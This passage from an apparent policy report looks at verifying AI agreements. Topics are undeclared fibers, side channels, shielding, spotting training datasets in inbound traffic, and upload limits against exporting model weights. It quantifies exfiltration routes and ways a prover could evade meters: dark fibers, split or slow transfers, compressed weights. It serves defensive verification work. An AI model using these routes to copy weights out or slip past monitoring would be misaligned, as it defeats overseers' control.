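| Management connections | Lines for administrators, alarms, building controls and suppliers' maintenance | Trace the cables from each controller, and reroute the traffic through a metered link |

Inspectors can count the fibers in a cable by opening it, but confirming where a fiber ends can be much harder. It may require access to a building in another city or country, where the agreement may give inspectors no rights. Management connections are easy to overlook because they normally carry very little traffic. Operators often keep a separate line for reaching machines when the main network fails, and even a 1 Gb/s line could carry a 1 TB model out in 2.2 hours.

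Random sampling, which works well for checking hashes, is a poor way to find a single undeclared cable. If a building has 10,000 fiber connections and one is undeclared, an inspector who checks 300 at random has a 3 percent chance of finding it. The verifier would do better to check every cable that crosses the outer wall, because there are far fewer of those.

If a data center already exists, inspectors can't observe its construction and have to rely more on drawings, surveys and later monitoring. Developers could design new data centers to be easier to inspect. Whitlock (2024) describes "safeguards by design", a voluntary practice in which a nuclear plant's developers consider the inspectors' needs early in the design process. A data center's developers could similarly bring all cables in through two or three rooms, along routes that inspectors can see from end to end. Most operators would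 want at least two entrances anyway, so that digging that accidentally cuts the cables at one entrance would not disconnect the site.

The declaration also goes out of date quickly, because AI chips often fail and operators want to replace them without delay. Harack and colleagues propose intensive initial inspections, followed by visits when the prover wants to change the hardware, when the verifier is suspicious, and at random times. They suggest that an inspector might have to be present whenever someone works on the chips, but they leave open how much this would slow the operator down.

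### What one unlit fiber could carry

The reason a meter on declared links proves nothing about an undeclared one is simple addition:

bytes leaving the building = bytes on metered links + bytes on all other paths

The meters measure traffic on the declared links and place no limit on traffic over hidden ones. A low total therefore rules out a large export over the declared links, but not a large export from the building by another route. A suspiciously low total might sometimes point to a hidden link, for instance if a facility claims a million users and its declared links carry almost nothing. But a prover who uses a hidden link only for exports can leave the declared traffic unchanged.

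Operators usually install more fibers than they need, because digging a trench costs far more than the extra fiber. The spare fibers, called unlit or dark fibers, pass through the same wall as the lit ones and may already run to another site. To put one into use, the operator needs a transceiver at each end and a connection to the internal network.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, has proposed retrofits for data centers that use ordinary transceivers of 200 or 400 Gb/s. At the higher of those speeds, which MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) mentions for links at the edge of a pod, a single fiber could carry:

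- a 1 TB model in 20 seconds
- 80 TB of training text in about 27 minutes
- 4.3 PB in a day, or about 4,300 copies of the model

For comparison, a text service with 200,000 GPUs might send out 600 Gb/s in total, so one extra fiber would add capacity equal to two thirds of the site's normal outbound traffic. Two fibers in each direction could carry the 800 Gb/s needed for conventional training across two sites with 1 TB updates. Equipment that sends several colors of light through the same fiber would let each fiber carry more.

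A visit is unlikely to coincide with a transfer that lasts 20 seconds. The IAEA guide covers some visits with two hours' notice or less, which still leaves enough time to unplug a transceiver. Unlit fibers therefore need protection between visits. The verifier could have them cut back at the wall, lock the ends in a sealed box or attach a detector that logs any light. Cutting is the simplest to check, but the operator would have to splice the fibers again, with inspectors present, before expanding its network.

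Cameras could cover the rooms where cables enter. Baker and colleagues suggest tamper-evident cameras like the IAEA's, and note that data centers already use security cameras. Harack and colleagues would add infrared cameras, acoustic detectors, radar and accelerometers. Such sensors could detect tampering with the hardware without revealing what the chips compute. Neither paper reports a test of how often a camera or sensor would catch someone connecting a cable.

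### Separation and shielding

Even if every cable were accounted for, data could still leave the building in other ways. It can travel as radio waves or light, as sound through air, metal or water, or as electrical signals in power lines and cooling water. People can also carry it out. When a machine gives information away through a physical effect, engineers call the path a side channel.

MIRI surveyed published demonstrations. In one, ordinary computer memory sent 100,000 bits per second by radio through a 15-centimeter concrete wall, a hundred times faster than the figure Cankaya gives for a similar method. At 100,000 bits per second, sending 1 TB would take about two and a half years. The fastest result in the survey was 17 Mb/s, using purpose-built equipment to send sound through about six centimeters of steel. At that speed, 1 TB would take about five days. These are laboratory results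 over short distances, so they do not show that anyone could get a model out of a guarded building this way, but they are fast enough that the verifier cannot consider only cables.

The proposed retrofits do not aim to block every bit. MIRI accepts leaks of a few thousand bits per second, because a covert channel that slow is useless for ordinary synchronized training. At 5,000 bits per second, even a model with 70 billion parameters would take more than three years to move, and 1 TB would need about 50 years. The calculation behind the defenses uses the Shannon–Hartley theorem, which gives the maximum rate of a noisy channel:

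C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

Here C is the rate in bits per second, B is the width of the frequency band in hertz, and S/N is the signal power divided by the noise power. The verifier can lower C by weakening the signal or adding noise. To limit a one-gigahertz band to 1,000 bits per second, the signal must be about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise, or 62 decibels below it.

MIRI's example design applies this to a group of eight racks, each a cabinet with 72 GPUs:

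- Metal walls enclose the group, with bends in the openings for air, water and cables. More sheets of metal separate the racks.
- Transmitters inside the enclosure produce radio noise that the prover cannot predict. Sensors listen for other signals, either while the transmitter pauses or by subtracting the known noise.
- Filters on the power cables block fast electrical signals.
- Air gaps and vibration-damping mounts keep sound from passing between racks. Cooling water falls through air in a transparent tank, which interrupts sound and exposes any cable in the pipe.
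- At the edge of the enclosure, the verifier's equipment regenerates the light signals, as the gateway device does.
- A plate of tempered glass under each rack shatters if someone drills through the floor.

The available test results cover only individual parts of the design, and nobody has reported a test of the whole. MIRI cites tests in which existing shielded enclosures reduced radio signals by 100 decibels, more than the 62 in the example. However, an enclosure for AI racks needs large openings for power and cooling, so MIRI's cheaper version also relies on added noise and sensors. Ordinary radios have reduced a known noise signal by 39 decibels by subtracting it. The design came out of a three-week research effort, and MIRI expects that the parties to an agreement would want to build a prototype and have people try to defeat it.

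Parts for an enclosure holding eight racks would cost an estimated $35,000 to $150,000, or about 0.1 to 0.5 percent of the racks' $32 million cost. The range is wide mainly because manufacturers now make suitable power filters largely by hand. A site with 200,000 GPUs would need about 350 enclosures, costing roughly $12 million to $52 million. Cankaya estimated that taps on the external traffic of a site that size would cost $885,000. By these figures, preventing data from going around the instruments would cost between 14 and 59 times as much as the instruments themselves. A single perimeter around the whole building might be cheaper, but it would allow uncontrolled communication inside.

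These figures exclude guards and inspections. Regenerating the light in every link would also cost more for training than for serving users, because a group of racks needs hundreds of transceivers at its edge to take part in a large training run but only a handful to serve users. MIRI estimates that hundreds of transceivers would cost a single-digit percentage of the price of the servers.

The limit of a few thousand bits per second applies to each enclosure, and a large site has many. If 350 enclosures each leaked 5,000 bits per second, the total would be 1.75 Mb/s, enough for 1 TB in about 53 days. The data would still have to get out of the building, and the prover would need hidden equipment in every enclosure, which would make it easier to find. If one rack in eight contains a device, inspectors who take apart ten racks at random and never overlook a device have a 74 percent chance of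 finding at least one. If there is only one device among the site's roughly 2,800 racks, the chance is below half a percent, but that device would need 50 years to leak the model. The shielding and the inspections therefore work well together, provided that the shielding performs as estimated. However, the inspections are expensive, because fully dismantling ten racks could destroy tens of millions of dollars' worth of hardware each time. MIRI is also unsure whether even destructive inspections would reliably find the best-hidden devices.

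### A sealed perimeter or several kinds of evidence

Harack and colleagues and Baker and colleagues both recommend recording network traffic, but they deal with the possibility of a missing link in different ways. Harack and colleagues start from a "digital perimeter", a boundary that data cannot cross without the verifier noticing. They describe four forms:

- An air gap, with no remote connections. People carry encrypted files in and out and deliver the keys separately.
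- Network verification, in which trusted hardware records commitments to all traffic at the boundary and possibly around each pod as well.
- A cryptographic boundary, where gateways encrypt everything that leaves with one key from each party, so that neither can read a copied file alone.
- A combination of network verification and the cryptographic boundary.

All four assume that inspectors have already shown that the hardware inside cannot communicate in any other way, and that nobody can bring in more hardware unnoticed. The instruments do not establish either condition. The paper warns that even the air gap is harder to achieve than it looks, because ruling out wires is fairly easy but ruling out every useful electromagnetic signal is not. It calls the perimeter imperfect and recommends combining it with other mechanisms.

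Placing one perimeter inside another helps in some cases. A prover who ran an undeclared fiber directly into a pod would have to get around the pod's instruments as well as those at the outer wall. But a finished model may be in a storage system outside the pods. The pod's instruments would have recorded a legitimate transfer to storage, and a hidden fiber from there to the outside would bypass the instruments at the outer wall.

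Baker and colleagues treat network taps as one of six layers of verification. The others are security features built into the AI chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. Baker and colleagues argue that each layer, fully implemented, could verify compliance by itself, so an agreement that used several layers would not depend on any single one. The taps they describe mainly record samples of the traffic between AI servers, while a digital perimeter has to cover everything that enters or leaves.

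The paper lists design information verification and cameras among 15 supplementary mechanisms, which it describes as too limited in scope or too easy to circumvent to count as layers. This ranking understates how much the taps depend on them. The paper's outline of how taps would work requires the verifier to limit communication through side channels, and it suggests using inspections, cameras, physical barriers and sensors to do so. Without those supplements, a tap layer would have the same gap as a meter on a declared link.

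The verifier can also use the other layers to check whether the declared work accounts for nearly all the computing that the chips did. This check doesn't require proof that the building has no unknown links. Power sensors could reveal a large training run that the prover didn't declare, even if its data traveled over a hidden fiber. Baker and colleagues caution that this method is imprecise and may miss a small share of the computing.

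Checking computing totals would be of little use against the export of a model that the prover had trained openly. Copying a file takes almost no computing, so the totals would still add up. Taps on the AI servers might also miss the copy if it came straight from storage. The layers most likely to help are those that rely on people. Baker and colleagues point out that construction and maintenance workers could report what they see, and that evading one layer may require accomplices who could expose the scheme through another. A state could limit that risk by using a small, carefully chosen group. Laying a new cable requires a trench, contractors and probably permits, but connecting a fiber that is already in the ground may take only one person at each end. Seals and light detectors on unlit fibers would cover this second case, where witnesses are least likely.

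## Detecting a training dataset on its way in, with the FineWeb corpus as example

Suppose inspectors have accounted for every cable into a building, so their meters record all the data that arrives by wire. The verifier wants to know whether that data included a training dataset. Large datasets are normal at a site that openly trains models, but one would be a warning sign at a site that the prover has declared for serving users only.

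FineWeb is a public collection of English web text for training language models. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, built it from the archives of Common Crawl, a foundation that regularly copies a large part of the web. At its release in 2024, the corpus had 15 trillion tokens and took up 44 TB. The dataset's page, Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, lists 18.5 trillion tokens and 50.4 TB for the July 2025 version, which was still the latest in June 2026. The calculations here use the original 15 trillion tokens, and using the current version would raise the results by almost a quarter.

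A meter would not necessarily register either of those sizes. They apply to Parquet files, a compressed table format, and would change in another format, according to a discussion started by qbin, in *Disk size of each dump*. The files also contain each page's address, crawl date and other details that training doesn't need. A prover who converted the text to token numbers before sending it would need about 17 bits per token:

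15 × 10^12 tokens × 17 bits / 8 = 32 TB

Transferring the dataset takes 43 minutes at 100 Gb/s. Spread over 90 days, the transfer needs a steady 33 Mb/s, which many home connections could handle. Compression could reduce the size further.

### Peak rates and running totals

Cankaya estimates that a 200,000-GPU text service receives about 11 Gb/s of prompts, so a transfer at 100 Gb/s would be easy to see. But the prover can also send the dataset slowly, so a running total kept for months is a better measure than the peak rate. How clearly the dataset shows up in that total depends on what else the site receives.

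| Site | Normal inbound text per day | Time to receive 32 TB of normal traffic | Increase from an extra 33 Mb/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 GPUs | 0.16 TB | 205 days | 230% |
| DeepSeek's service in February 2025, about 1,800 GPUs | 2.4 TB | 13 days | 15% |
| 200,000 GPUs | 119 TB | 6.4 hours | 0.3% |

The first and last rows follow from Cankaya's estimates. The middle row uses real traffic from *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025), which reports 608 billion input tokens in 24 hours, or 2.4 TB at four bytes per token. FineWeb would more than triple the inbound traffic for three months at the smallest site, but would be indistinguishable from daily variation at the largest.

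Adding up the daily readings helps even at the largest site. Suppose the part of its traffic that the verifier can't explain varies at random by 1 percent, or 1.2 TB a day. The hidden transfer adds only 0.35 TB a day, but that comes to 32 TB over 90 days. The random variation partly cancels out, so its total grows only with the square root of the number of days, to about 11 TB. The transfer is then almost three times the typical variation, which is enough to justify questions.

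However, a constant error does not cancel out. If the verifier's estimate of normal traffic is always 1 percent too high, the error reaches 107 TB in 90 days, more than three times the size of the dataset. The estimate also needs frequent updates, because when traffic grows quickly, the previous quarter's traffic is a poor guide to what is normal. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google's model interfaces for developers were handling nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in October 2026, 40 percent more than three months earlier. At that rate, 15 trillion tokens go by in under eight hours, although the figure covers all of Google's sites.

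The total also has to cover all links and addresses together, because a state can split a file transfer among them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that limits on the size of a single workload are unlikely to work between states for a similar reason. A state is in effect one customer and can split a large job into harmless-looking pieces.

### What a petabyte threshold would catch

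An agreement might set a fixed threshold, such as one petabyte of inbound data in 90 days. The table compares FineWeb with its raw source material and with image and video collections. Common Crawl's June 2026 archive is about 91 TB compressed (Common Crawl, 2026). The image and video rows are illustrative and assume 200 kilobytes per image and 5 Mb/s for video.

| Data | Size | Time at 100 Gb/s | Steady rate over 90 days | Above 1 PB? |
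|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb as 17-bit tokens | 32 TB | 43 minutes | 33 Mb/s | No |
| FineWeb, current files | 50.4 TB | 67 minutes | 52 Mb/s | No |
| One raw web crawl | 91 TB | 2 hours | 94 Mb/s | No |
| One billion pictures | 200 TB | 4.4 hours | 206 Mb/s | No |
| One million hours of video | 2.25 PB | 2.1 days | 2.3 Gb/s | Yes |
| 96 raw web crawls | 8.7 PB | 8 days | 9 Gb/s | Yes |

The threshold would catch training on a very large video collection, unless the prover first reduced the resolution. It would miss many image collections and almost all text. A petabyte of 17-bit tokens is about 470 trillion tokens, or 31 times the original FineWeb.

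It would catch a prover who brought in raw web pages and filtered them on site, since the 96 crawls behind the original FineWeb would come to almost 9 PB if each were as large as the one from June 2026. But a prover could filter the pages at any ordinary computing center and send only the result. The June 2025 crawl takes up only 0.42 TB in FineWeb, less than half a percent of the size of the raw June 2026 archive.

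The same threshold would also cause repeated false alarms at a large text service, because the prompts sent to a 200,000-GPU service add up to a petabyte in less than nine days. A single byte limit is therefore a poor fit for the full range of sites. A site that only trains could have a limit of a few terabytes beyond its declared datasets, while a large service needs a limit on the traffic that the prover can't explain.

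### When inbound bulk stands out

At a site serving text, a large inbound transfer stands out because streamed answers normally use far more data than prompts. Cankaya and colleagues therefore assume that outbound traffic is at least of the same order of magnitude as inbound. They calculate that outbound data would be ten times larger even if prompts had 20 times as many tokens as answers. But that calculation seems to count one byte per input token, and at the usual four bytes, outbound data would be 2.5 times larger.

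DeepSeek's figures fit the general assumption. Its service generated 168 billion tokens in the same 24 hours, so at 250 bytes per streamed token it would have sent out about 17 times as much data as it received.

AI agents can reverse the ratio. A coding agent works in many steps, and after each one it may send the whole session history back to the model. vLLM (2026), a project that develops software for running language models, describes a benchmark built from real coding sessions. The median request had 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens. That is about 570 kilobytes in and 110 kilobytes out, so inbound traffic would be about five times outbound traffic.

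More than 96 percent of the input repeated text that the servers had already processed. If the service kept that text on site and customers sent only new text, inbound traffic could be about 25 times smaller. The verifier therefore needs to know how the service handles long sessions before deciding what ratio is normal.

Timing is another clue, but a weak one because the sender can choose when to send. DeepSeek's load was high during the day and low at night, and a bulk transfer need not follow that pattern. DeepSeek also moved servers from inference to research and training at night, so a site may have a legitimate use for both prompts and datasets.

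### Lawful flows that resemble a dataset

Several ordinary activities bring in large amounts of data:

- Customers upload documents, pictures, audio and video. A meter can't distinguish a film archive sent for transcription from a training set.
- AI services fetch web pages to answer questions. Common Crawl's June archive contains 2.1 billion pages from 40.8 million hosts, collected in about two weeks. A service that looked up as many pages would receive a similar amount of data, also from a very large number of addresses.
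- Other sites send backups. A site that receives 1 PB of them a day takes in as much data as FineWeb's tokens every 46 minutes.
- Operators load new models. Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, stores most of them in four bits, as SGLang describes, so its weights take up at least 1.4 TB. About 23 such files equal FineWeb. A model has to enter a building only once, however, so repeated loading from outside would need an explanation.
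- Companies license or download datasets for legitimate training.

The prover can declare most of these flows in advance. Purdue RCAC (2026), a university computing center, already publishes much of the necessary information about one of its own downloads. The entry lists the source (Common Crawl's January 2026 text files), the download date, the size of 6.5 TB and the number of files, 100,000. A verifier could subtract declared transfers like this one from the total:

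unexplained inflow = total inbound − expected user traffic − declared transfers

Backups and customer uploads are the hardest to subtract. They are large and irregular, and the prover may not know what they contain. An agreement could require backups to go to a separate storage site with no AI chips. This would remove the largest of these flows from the meter but leave customer uploads.

To check a declared dataset's content as well as its size, the verifier needs hashes. For a public corpus, the verifier could download its own copy, hash it in the agreed way and compare the result with the gateway device's record, without asking the prover to reveal anything. Both sides would have to use the same version. Hugging Face reprocessed 11 of FineWeb's crawls in May 2024 to fix an error, and in January 2025 it added about 400 billion tokens and removed some websites after a legal notice.

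Any change to the data changes its hash, so this method can confirm that a declared dataset is what the prover says it is, but it doesn't work for finding a forbidden one. If a prover reordered the pages of FineWeb, the resulting file would match no published hash.

### Data already on site

A meter has no record of data that arrived before its installation. If a site already held an earlier version of FineWeb, keeping it current would take very little traffic. The six crawls from January to June 2025 added 2.9 TB, an average of 1.5 Mb/s over those six months.

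The remedy is an opening inventory, taken before metering starts. The prover would list all its storage, say what each part contains and provide hashes of the data in small blocks. The verifier would pick blocks at random and have the evaluation facility open them. If 32 TB of a site's 100 PB of storage held a dataset declared as something else, checking about 9,400 random blocks would give a 95 percent chance of finding part of it. That many checks is feasible, and a larger dataset would require fewer.

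However, the list has to be complete, covering the drives and memory inside servers as well as the storage systems. A site with 200,000 GPUs has about 25,000 servers, and 32 TB divided among them is only 1.3 GB each. Inspectors would have to count drives and either restart the servers or check their memory. Baker and colleagues suggest that network taps able to upload data might verify that most of a cluster's memory holds known data, such as random numbers or a particular model. That would not be enough here, because the unverified memory could easily hold the whole corpus. Files encrypted with customers' own keys are another gap, since the prover may be unable to decrypt them.

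An inventory of data also becomes outdated because data can be copied without limit and AI chips can produce more of it. Nuclear inspectors don't have this problem because uranium doesn't multiply in storage, so they can compare the opening stock, the deliveries and the removals with what is left.

One dataset can also be used for many training runs, and a meter on the external links would not detect any of them. Hugging Face trained small models on samples of FineWeb to test the dataset's filters, some on 27 billion tokens and some on 350 billion. The larger sample is about 0.7 TB at 17 bits per token.

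To detect repeated use, the verifier would have to monitor reads from storage. Cankaya proposes placing taps between the storage systems and the AI chips to hash the data, as the gateway device does. The verifier could then tell which datasets and models the chips loaded, and when. He estimates that the taps would cost roughly 0.3 to 0.5 percent as much as the data center, or $28 million to $47 million for the $9.3 billion site, and more if the operator has to replace optical parts.

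Counting the bytes read would not be enough. Reading FineWeb's tokens once during a 90-day training run takes an average of 33 Mb/s, the same rate as bringing them into the data center over that time. By contrast, DeepSeek's *open infra index* reports that the company's file system delivered 6.6 tebibytes per second (about 58 Tb/s) in a test with 180 machines. DeepSeek used the same file system for datasets, checkpoints and the stored parts of users' conversations. Monitors could not pick out the dataset in that traffic without hashes that link each read to a declared file. Even with hashes, the taps would miss later reads of data that a server keeps in its own memory or on its own drives.

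### Generated data and small datasets

A site can also produce training text itself. At the output rate that Cankaya estimates, 200,000 GPUs could write 15 trillion tokens in about 14 hours, or in 58 days using 1 percent of their capacity. Generated text cannot fully replace text written by people, but developers can use models to rewrite or extend the text they have. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from scores on its own attempts at a task, so most of its training text is generated on site.

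An initial inventory does not cover data created later. The prover could add any datasets generated by a model to its declaration, with their hashes and the model's name, and storage taps could record when the chips read an undeclared file. The verifier would also need evidence of what the chips were used for, because generating text for training looks much like answering users.

Post-training, which turns a model that only continues text into a useful assistant, needs far less data. Anthropic published one such dataset, hh-rlhf, which records people's preferences between pairs of answers. It had 169,000 rows in a June 2026 Hugging Face listing. Even at a generous ten kilobytes per row, it would total 1.7 GB and cross a 100 Gb/s link in about 0.14 seconds. The listing also includes a 25,000-row dataset that, judging by its title, was distilled from Claude Mythos, one of Anthropic's models.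 Distillation trains one model on another's answers, so a small file can transfer some of what an expensive model has learned.

No practical limit on inbound volume would catch files this small. Random checks of the gateway's hashes would do little better. The 1.7 GB set is about 0.0014 percent of a day's inbound traffic at the 200,000-GPU site, so the verifier would need around 210,000 challenges to have a 95 percent chance of hitting part of it. Even if a challenge did hit the set, a customer might have uploaded it for a lawful purpose.

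Storage taps offer a better chance if they hash every read rather than a sample. At a site declared for serving users only, the chips should load little from storage besides approved models, saved conversations and customers' files, and the prover would have to account for anything else. The taps would still miss a post-training set that goes straight from an incoming connection into a server's memory. The verifier would then have to look for evidence of the training itself, either in the traffic between chips or in the new version of the model.

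## Upload limits against the export of model weights

The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, whereas a post-training dataset can be too small to notice. If an upload limit caps how much data a data center can send out per day, copying a large model over its links takes days or months, even for someone who controls every computer inside. At least one AI company already uses such limits against thieves, but an agreement between states would have to use them against the model's owner, which is harder.

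Ryan Greenblatt made the case for upload limits in 2024, in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. Model weights are much larger than most secrets that people try to protect, such as emails and source code, and much larger than the text that a model writes. A developer might therefore be able to set a limit that leaves room for the model's answers to customers but is too low for the weights to get out in a reasonable time.

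How well an upload limit works against weight export depends on how much a model writes over its lifetime, which Greenblatt estimated from scaling laws. These laws relate a model's size to the amount of training data that makes the best use of a given budget. The usual rule is about 20 training tokens per parameter. If customers used a model for vastly more tokens than it was trained on, the developer would do better to spend more on training and offer a better model. Greenblatt therefore expected a company's best model to process at most 10 to 100 times as many tokens in use as in training, and possibly far fewer. Most of those would be prompts, which don't have to leave the building. Total output would then exceed the model's size by at most a few orders of magnitude. The argument fits cheaper models less well because developers train them to write enormous amounts of text.

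Greenblatt, who is not a security expert, estimated about a 25 percent chance that upload limits could cheaply prevent anyone from extracting the weights without getting past the building's physical security, and about a 60 percent chance that they would at least be a useful line of defense.

### Model sizes and days to export

The time that a limit buys follows from one division:

days to export = model size / permitted daily output

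Rinberg and co-authors estimate that OpenAI produces about 1 TB of text a day and that a leading model also takes up about 1 TB. An upload limit just high enough for the text would therefore delay the export of a model by about a day. DeepSeek's service had nearly the same ratio of daily text to model size in February 2025. It generated 168 billion tokens in 24 hours, or 0.67 TB at four bytes per token. Its models had 671 billion parameters each, or 0.67 TB at one byte per parameter.

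A model's file size depends on how many bits the developer uses to store each parameter. Training commonly uses 16 bits, and developers often round to eight or four to reduce the cost of serving the model. A checkpoint for resuming training is much larger. With Adam, a widely used training algorithm, it typically stores each weight and two running averages at 32 bits each, or 12 bytes per parameter. The table applies these figures to Kimi K3, the open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters.

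| Form of Kimi K3 | Bytes per parameter | Size | Days at 1 TB a day | Days at 100 GB a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 2 | 5.6 TB | 5.6 | 56 |
| 8-bit weights | 1 | 2.8 TB | 2.8 | 28 |
| 4-bit weights | 0.5 | 1.4 TB | 1.4 | 14 |
| Training checkpoint with Adam | 12 | 33.6 TB | 34 | 336 |

The last row is an example; other training algorithms store less. The four-bit row matters most for setting a limit, because the published version, at little more than 1.4 TB, is all someone needs to run the model elsewhere. A limit based on the full checkpoint would be 24 times too high.

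One terabyte a day is a steady 93 Mb/s, which is very little for a large data center. At Cankaya's estimated output rate, a text service with 200,000 GPUs would produce about 26 trillion tokens a day, or 104 TB of plain text. Under an upload limit that high, the four-bit weights of Kimi K3 could be exported in 19 minutes. If the service used OpenAI's streaming format and the limit were raised to fit it, the export could take 19 seconds.

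The limit also has to be higher than the average output, because demand varies over the day. Suppose a service writes 1 TB a day but needs twice its average rate at midday. A rate limit then has to allow the equivalent of 2 TB a day, and someone exporting a model could use the spare terabyte without delaying any answers. A second limit on the daily total would remove most of this spare capacity.

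### Anthropic's limits

Anthropic announced upload limits in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections than its earlier models. The limits, which the company called "egress bandwidth controls" and described as preliminary, were among more than 100 security controls. They restrict the flow of data out of the computing environments that hold model weights. If unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft, security systems can block the traffic.

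In its fuller report on those protections, Anthropic described most of them as established good practice but the upload limits as more experimental. The limits were not yet low enough to make it very difficult for a thief to remove the weights before someone noticed, but Anthropic expected them to become so "over time". As a side benefit, the company reported, setting the limits required it to find out what data was leaving its systems and by which route. A prover preparing a link declaration would have to do the same work.

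Anthropic wrote in its February 2026 risk report that the controls make removing "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect, but it did not claim that they make removal impossible. It repeated the description in an April report on its Claude Mythos Preview model. Neither report gives the actual limit, so outsiders can't work out how many days it would delay an export.

In both reports, the protections are also not supposed to withstand the most capable state attackers or insiders with access to the systems that process the weights. Under an agreement, the prover would belong to at least one of those groups and often to both. Anthropic's experience is therefore evidence that a large provider can operate with outbound limits, but it provides little evidence about whether those limits would stop a state that owns the data center.

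Anthropic has also worked on isolating its systems completely. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the company doubted in May 2026 that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would slow down its staff, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had done less work on the physical security that isolation would need.

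### The draft Security Level 5 standard

Security Level 5 (SL5) is the highest of five levels that the research organization RAND proposed in 2024 for protecting model weights. A task force of engineers and security specialists is now developing a standard for it. The first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), is meant to protect weights against an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

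The draft divides a company's systems into two zones. Computers that need direct access to the weights are in a "weight enclave", which must fit inside one building. Other research systems are in a wider network, which can span several sites but has no outside connection. Hardware at the edge of each enclave limits the rate of outbound traffic. Software restrictions can fail if an attacker takes over the machines that enforce them, but the physical limit still holds. Thiergart and colleagues intend the limit to prevent theft even if every alarm fails.

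The draft gives no figure for the limit. Each organization is supposed to set its own, based on the size of its models and the time an attacker might have. Thiergart and colleagues assume that the models are much larger than the outputs that have to leave the enclave, and say that other controls are necessary where this isn't true. They suggest keeping the outputs small by, for example, discarding the model's intermediate reasoning and combining results before sending them out. Anything too large for the limit has to travel on encrypted physical media, so it has to be controlled at the site's exits instead of on the network link.

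The assumption is more realistic for the draft's main case, a developer close to automating AI research, than for a public chatbot. Such a developer's models create most of their value by working inside the company. A model might run thousands of experiments and send out only a short summary. A chatbot provider with a billion users has no comparable way to keep its output inside.

Even a well-chosen upload limit, like the gateway device, does little to stop small amounts of valuable data from leaving. The draft's list of assets to protect includes research, software and model outputs that others could use to train an imitation. An algorithm that makes training twice as efficient may fit in a few kilobytes.

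### Changing the ratio

A limit just high enough for a provider's normal text may delay the export of the weights by only a day, so most proposals try to reduce the output that has to leave the data center. The table shows what several measures would do in Rinberg's example of 1 TB of text a day and a 1 TB model. Each row assumes that the provider uses only that measure and lowers the limit accordingly. The last column applies to an owner who controls all the sites.

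| Measure | Daily output an exporter could use | Days for a thief in one site | Days for the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 TB | 1 | 1 |
| Dividing users among ten sites | 100 GB per site | 10 | 1 |
| Compressing text with a language model | 100 GB | 10 | 10 |
| Shortening answers, then compressing them | 30 GB | 33 | 33 |
| Rerunning outputs to check them | less than 5 GB | more than 200 | more than 200 |

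If ten sites share the users equally, each needs only a tenth of the output, so a thief who has broken into one site needs ten times as long to send out the weights. But an owner can send a different tenth of the model from each site and finish in a day, so a verifier has to limit the sites' combined output. Dividing the users also puts a copy of the weights at each site, and inspectors have to watch all ten.

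**Text compression.** Ordinary compression software reduces text to about a third of its size. A language model can do better because it predicts which token is likely to come next. In a method called arithmetic coding, a token with probability *p* takes about −log₂(*p*) bits. A token that the model considered 50 percent likely takes one bit, and one that it considered 90 percent likely takes 0.15 bits. Greenblatt proposed using this between two data centers:

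1. The outer data center receives a customer's prompt and forwards it with an identification number and a random seed.
2. The inner data center, which holds the valuable model, writes the answer.
3. It compresses the answer using the predictions of a weaker model that the developer can afford to lose.
4. The outer data center has the same weaker model, reverses the compression and sends the answer to the customer.

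Greenblatt thought it plausible that this could reduce an average token to 0.1 bits. When Rinberg and co-authors tried such compression on real chatbot conversations, a general-purpose model reduced the text to 18 percent of its original size, and versions trained for particular subjects reduced it to 9 or 10 percent. At 10 percent, a four-byte token takes 3.2 bits, about 30 times Greenblatt's figure. Greenblatt also suggested training the valuable model to write more predictable answers, which might narrow the gap.

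Providers can shrink the output further if the customer doesn't need the exact wording. Asking a model to rewrite its answers as briefly as possible before compression reduced them to about 3 percent of their original size on mathematics and coding problems. In the most extreme version, a weaker model in the outer data center attempts the problem and asks the stronger model ten yes-or-no questions, and the stronger model sends back ten one-bit replies instead of an answer. This reduced the output to between 0.06 and 0.4 percent when it worked. However, it made up only 23 to 72 percent of the difference in performance between the two models on easier tests and 7 to 38 percent on harder ones, and a service that fails this often would be hard to sell.

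**Checking outputs.** Compression leaves less room for an export, but it doesn't show that the remaining data is really text, which reruns can do. Rinberg and co-authors started from Anthropic's upload limits in their work on reruns. Reruns would stretch a 1 TB export to more than 200 days.

Compression and reruns remove some of the same spare capacity, so this factor of 200 can't be multiplied by the factor of ten from compression to give 2,000 days. Compressed answers take about 3.2 bits per token, and reruns leave room for roughly 0.1 hidden bits, so adding reruns to compression improves the result by a factor of about 30, from 10 days to around 300. The gain is also smaller at a very large site, where the same leak per token could add up to the 40 Mb/s that Cankaya and colleagues calculated.

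In October 2026, Anthropic reported a prototype output check that runs on real traffic alongside its live service and tests whether the answers come from a specific set of weights. For the project, the company also began signing all its internal token traffic so that its systems can detect alterations, and the signatures soon exposed one rare, harmless fault. The project suggests that such checks can run at commercial scale, but Anthropic has not said how much hidden data could still get past them. A verifier would also need checks it could trust without relying on the company.

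**Smaller weights.** Weights can be compressed as well, which reduces the numerator of the ratio. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) reported compressing the weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter model to a sixteenth of their 16-bit size with little loss of quality. If the same were possible with Kimi K3, its weights would take up 350 GB and could leave in three and a half days under a limit of 100 GB a day, a quarter of the time needed for the four-bit version. That would undo a large part of the gain from compressing text. Kimi K3 is almost 2,000 times larger than the model tested, so it is uncertain how well the result carries over. Still, a verifier should set the limit using the smallest useful copy, with a margin for better compression in the future.

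### A limit that binds the owner

Greenblatt, Anthropic and the Security Level 5 draft all assume that the owner wants the limit to work. Under an agreement, the owner may be trying to get around the limit, in which case several of the defenses stop working.

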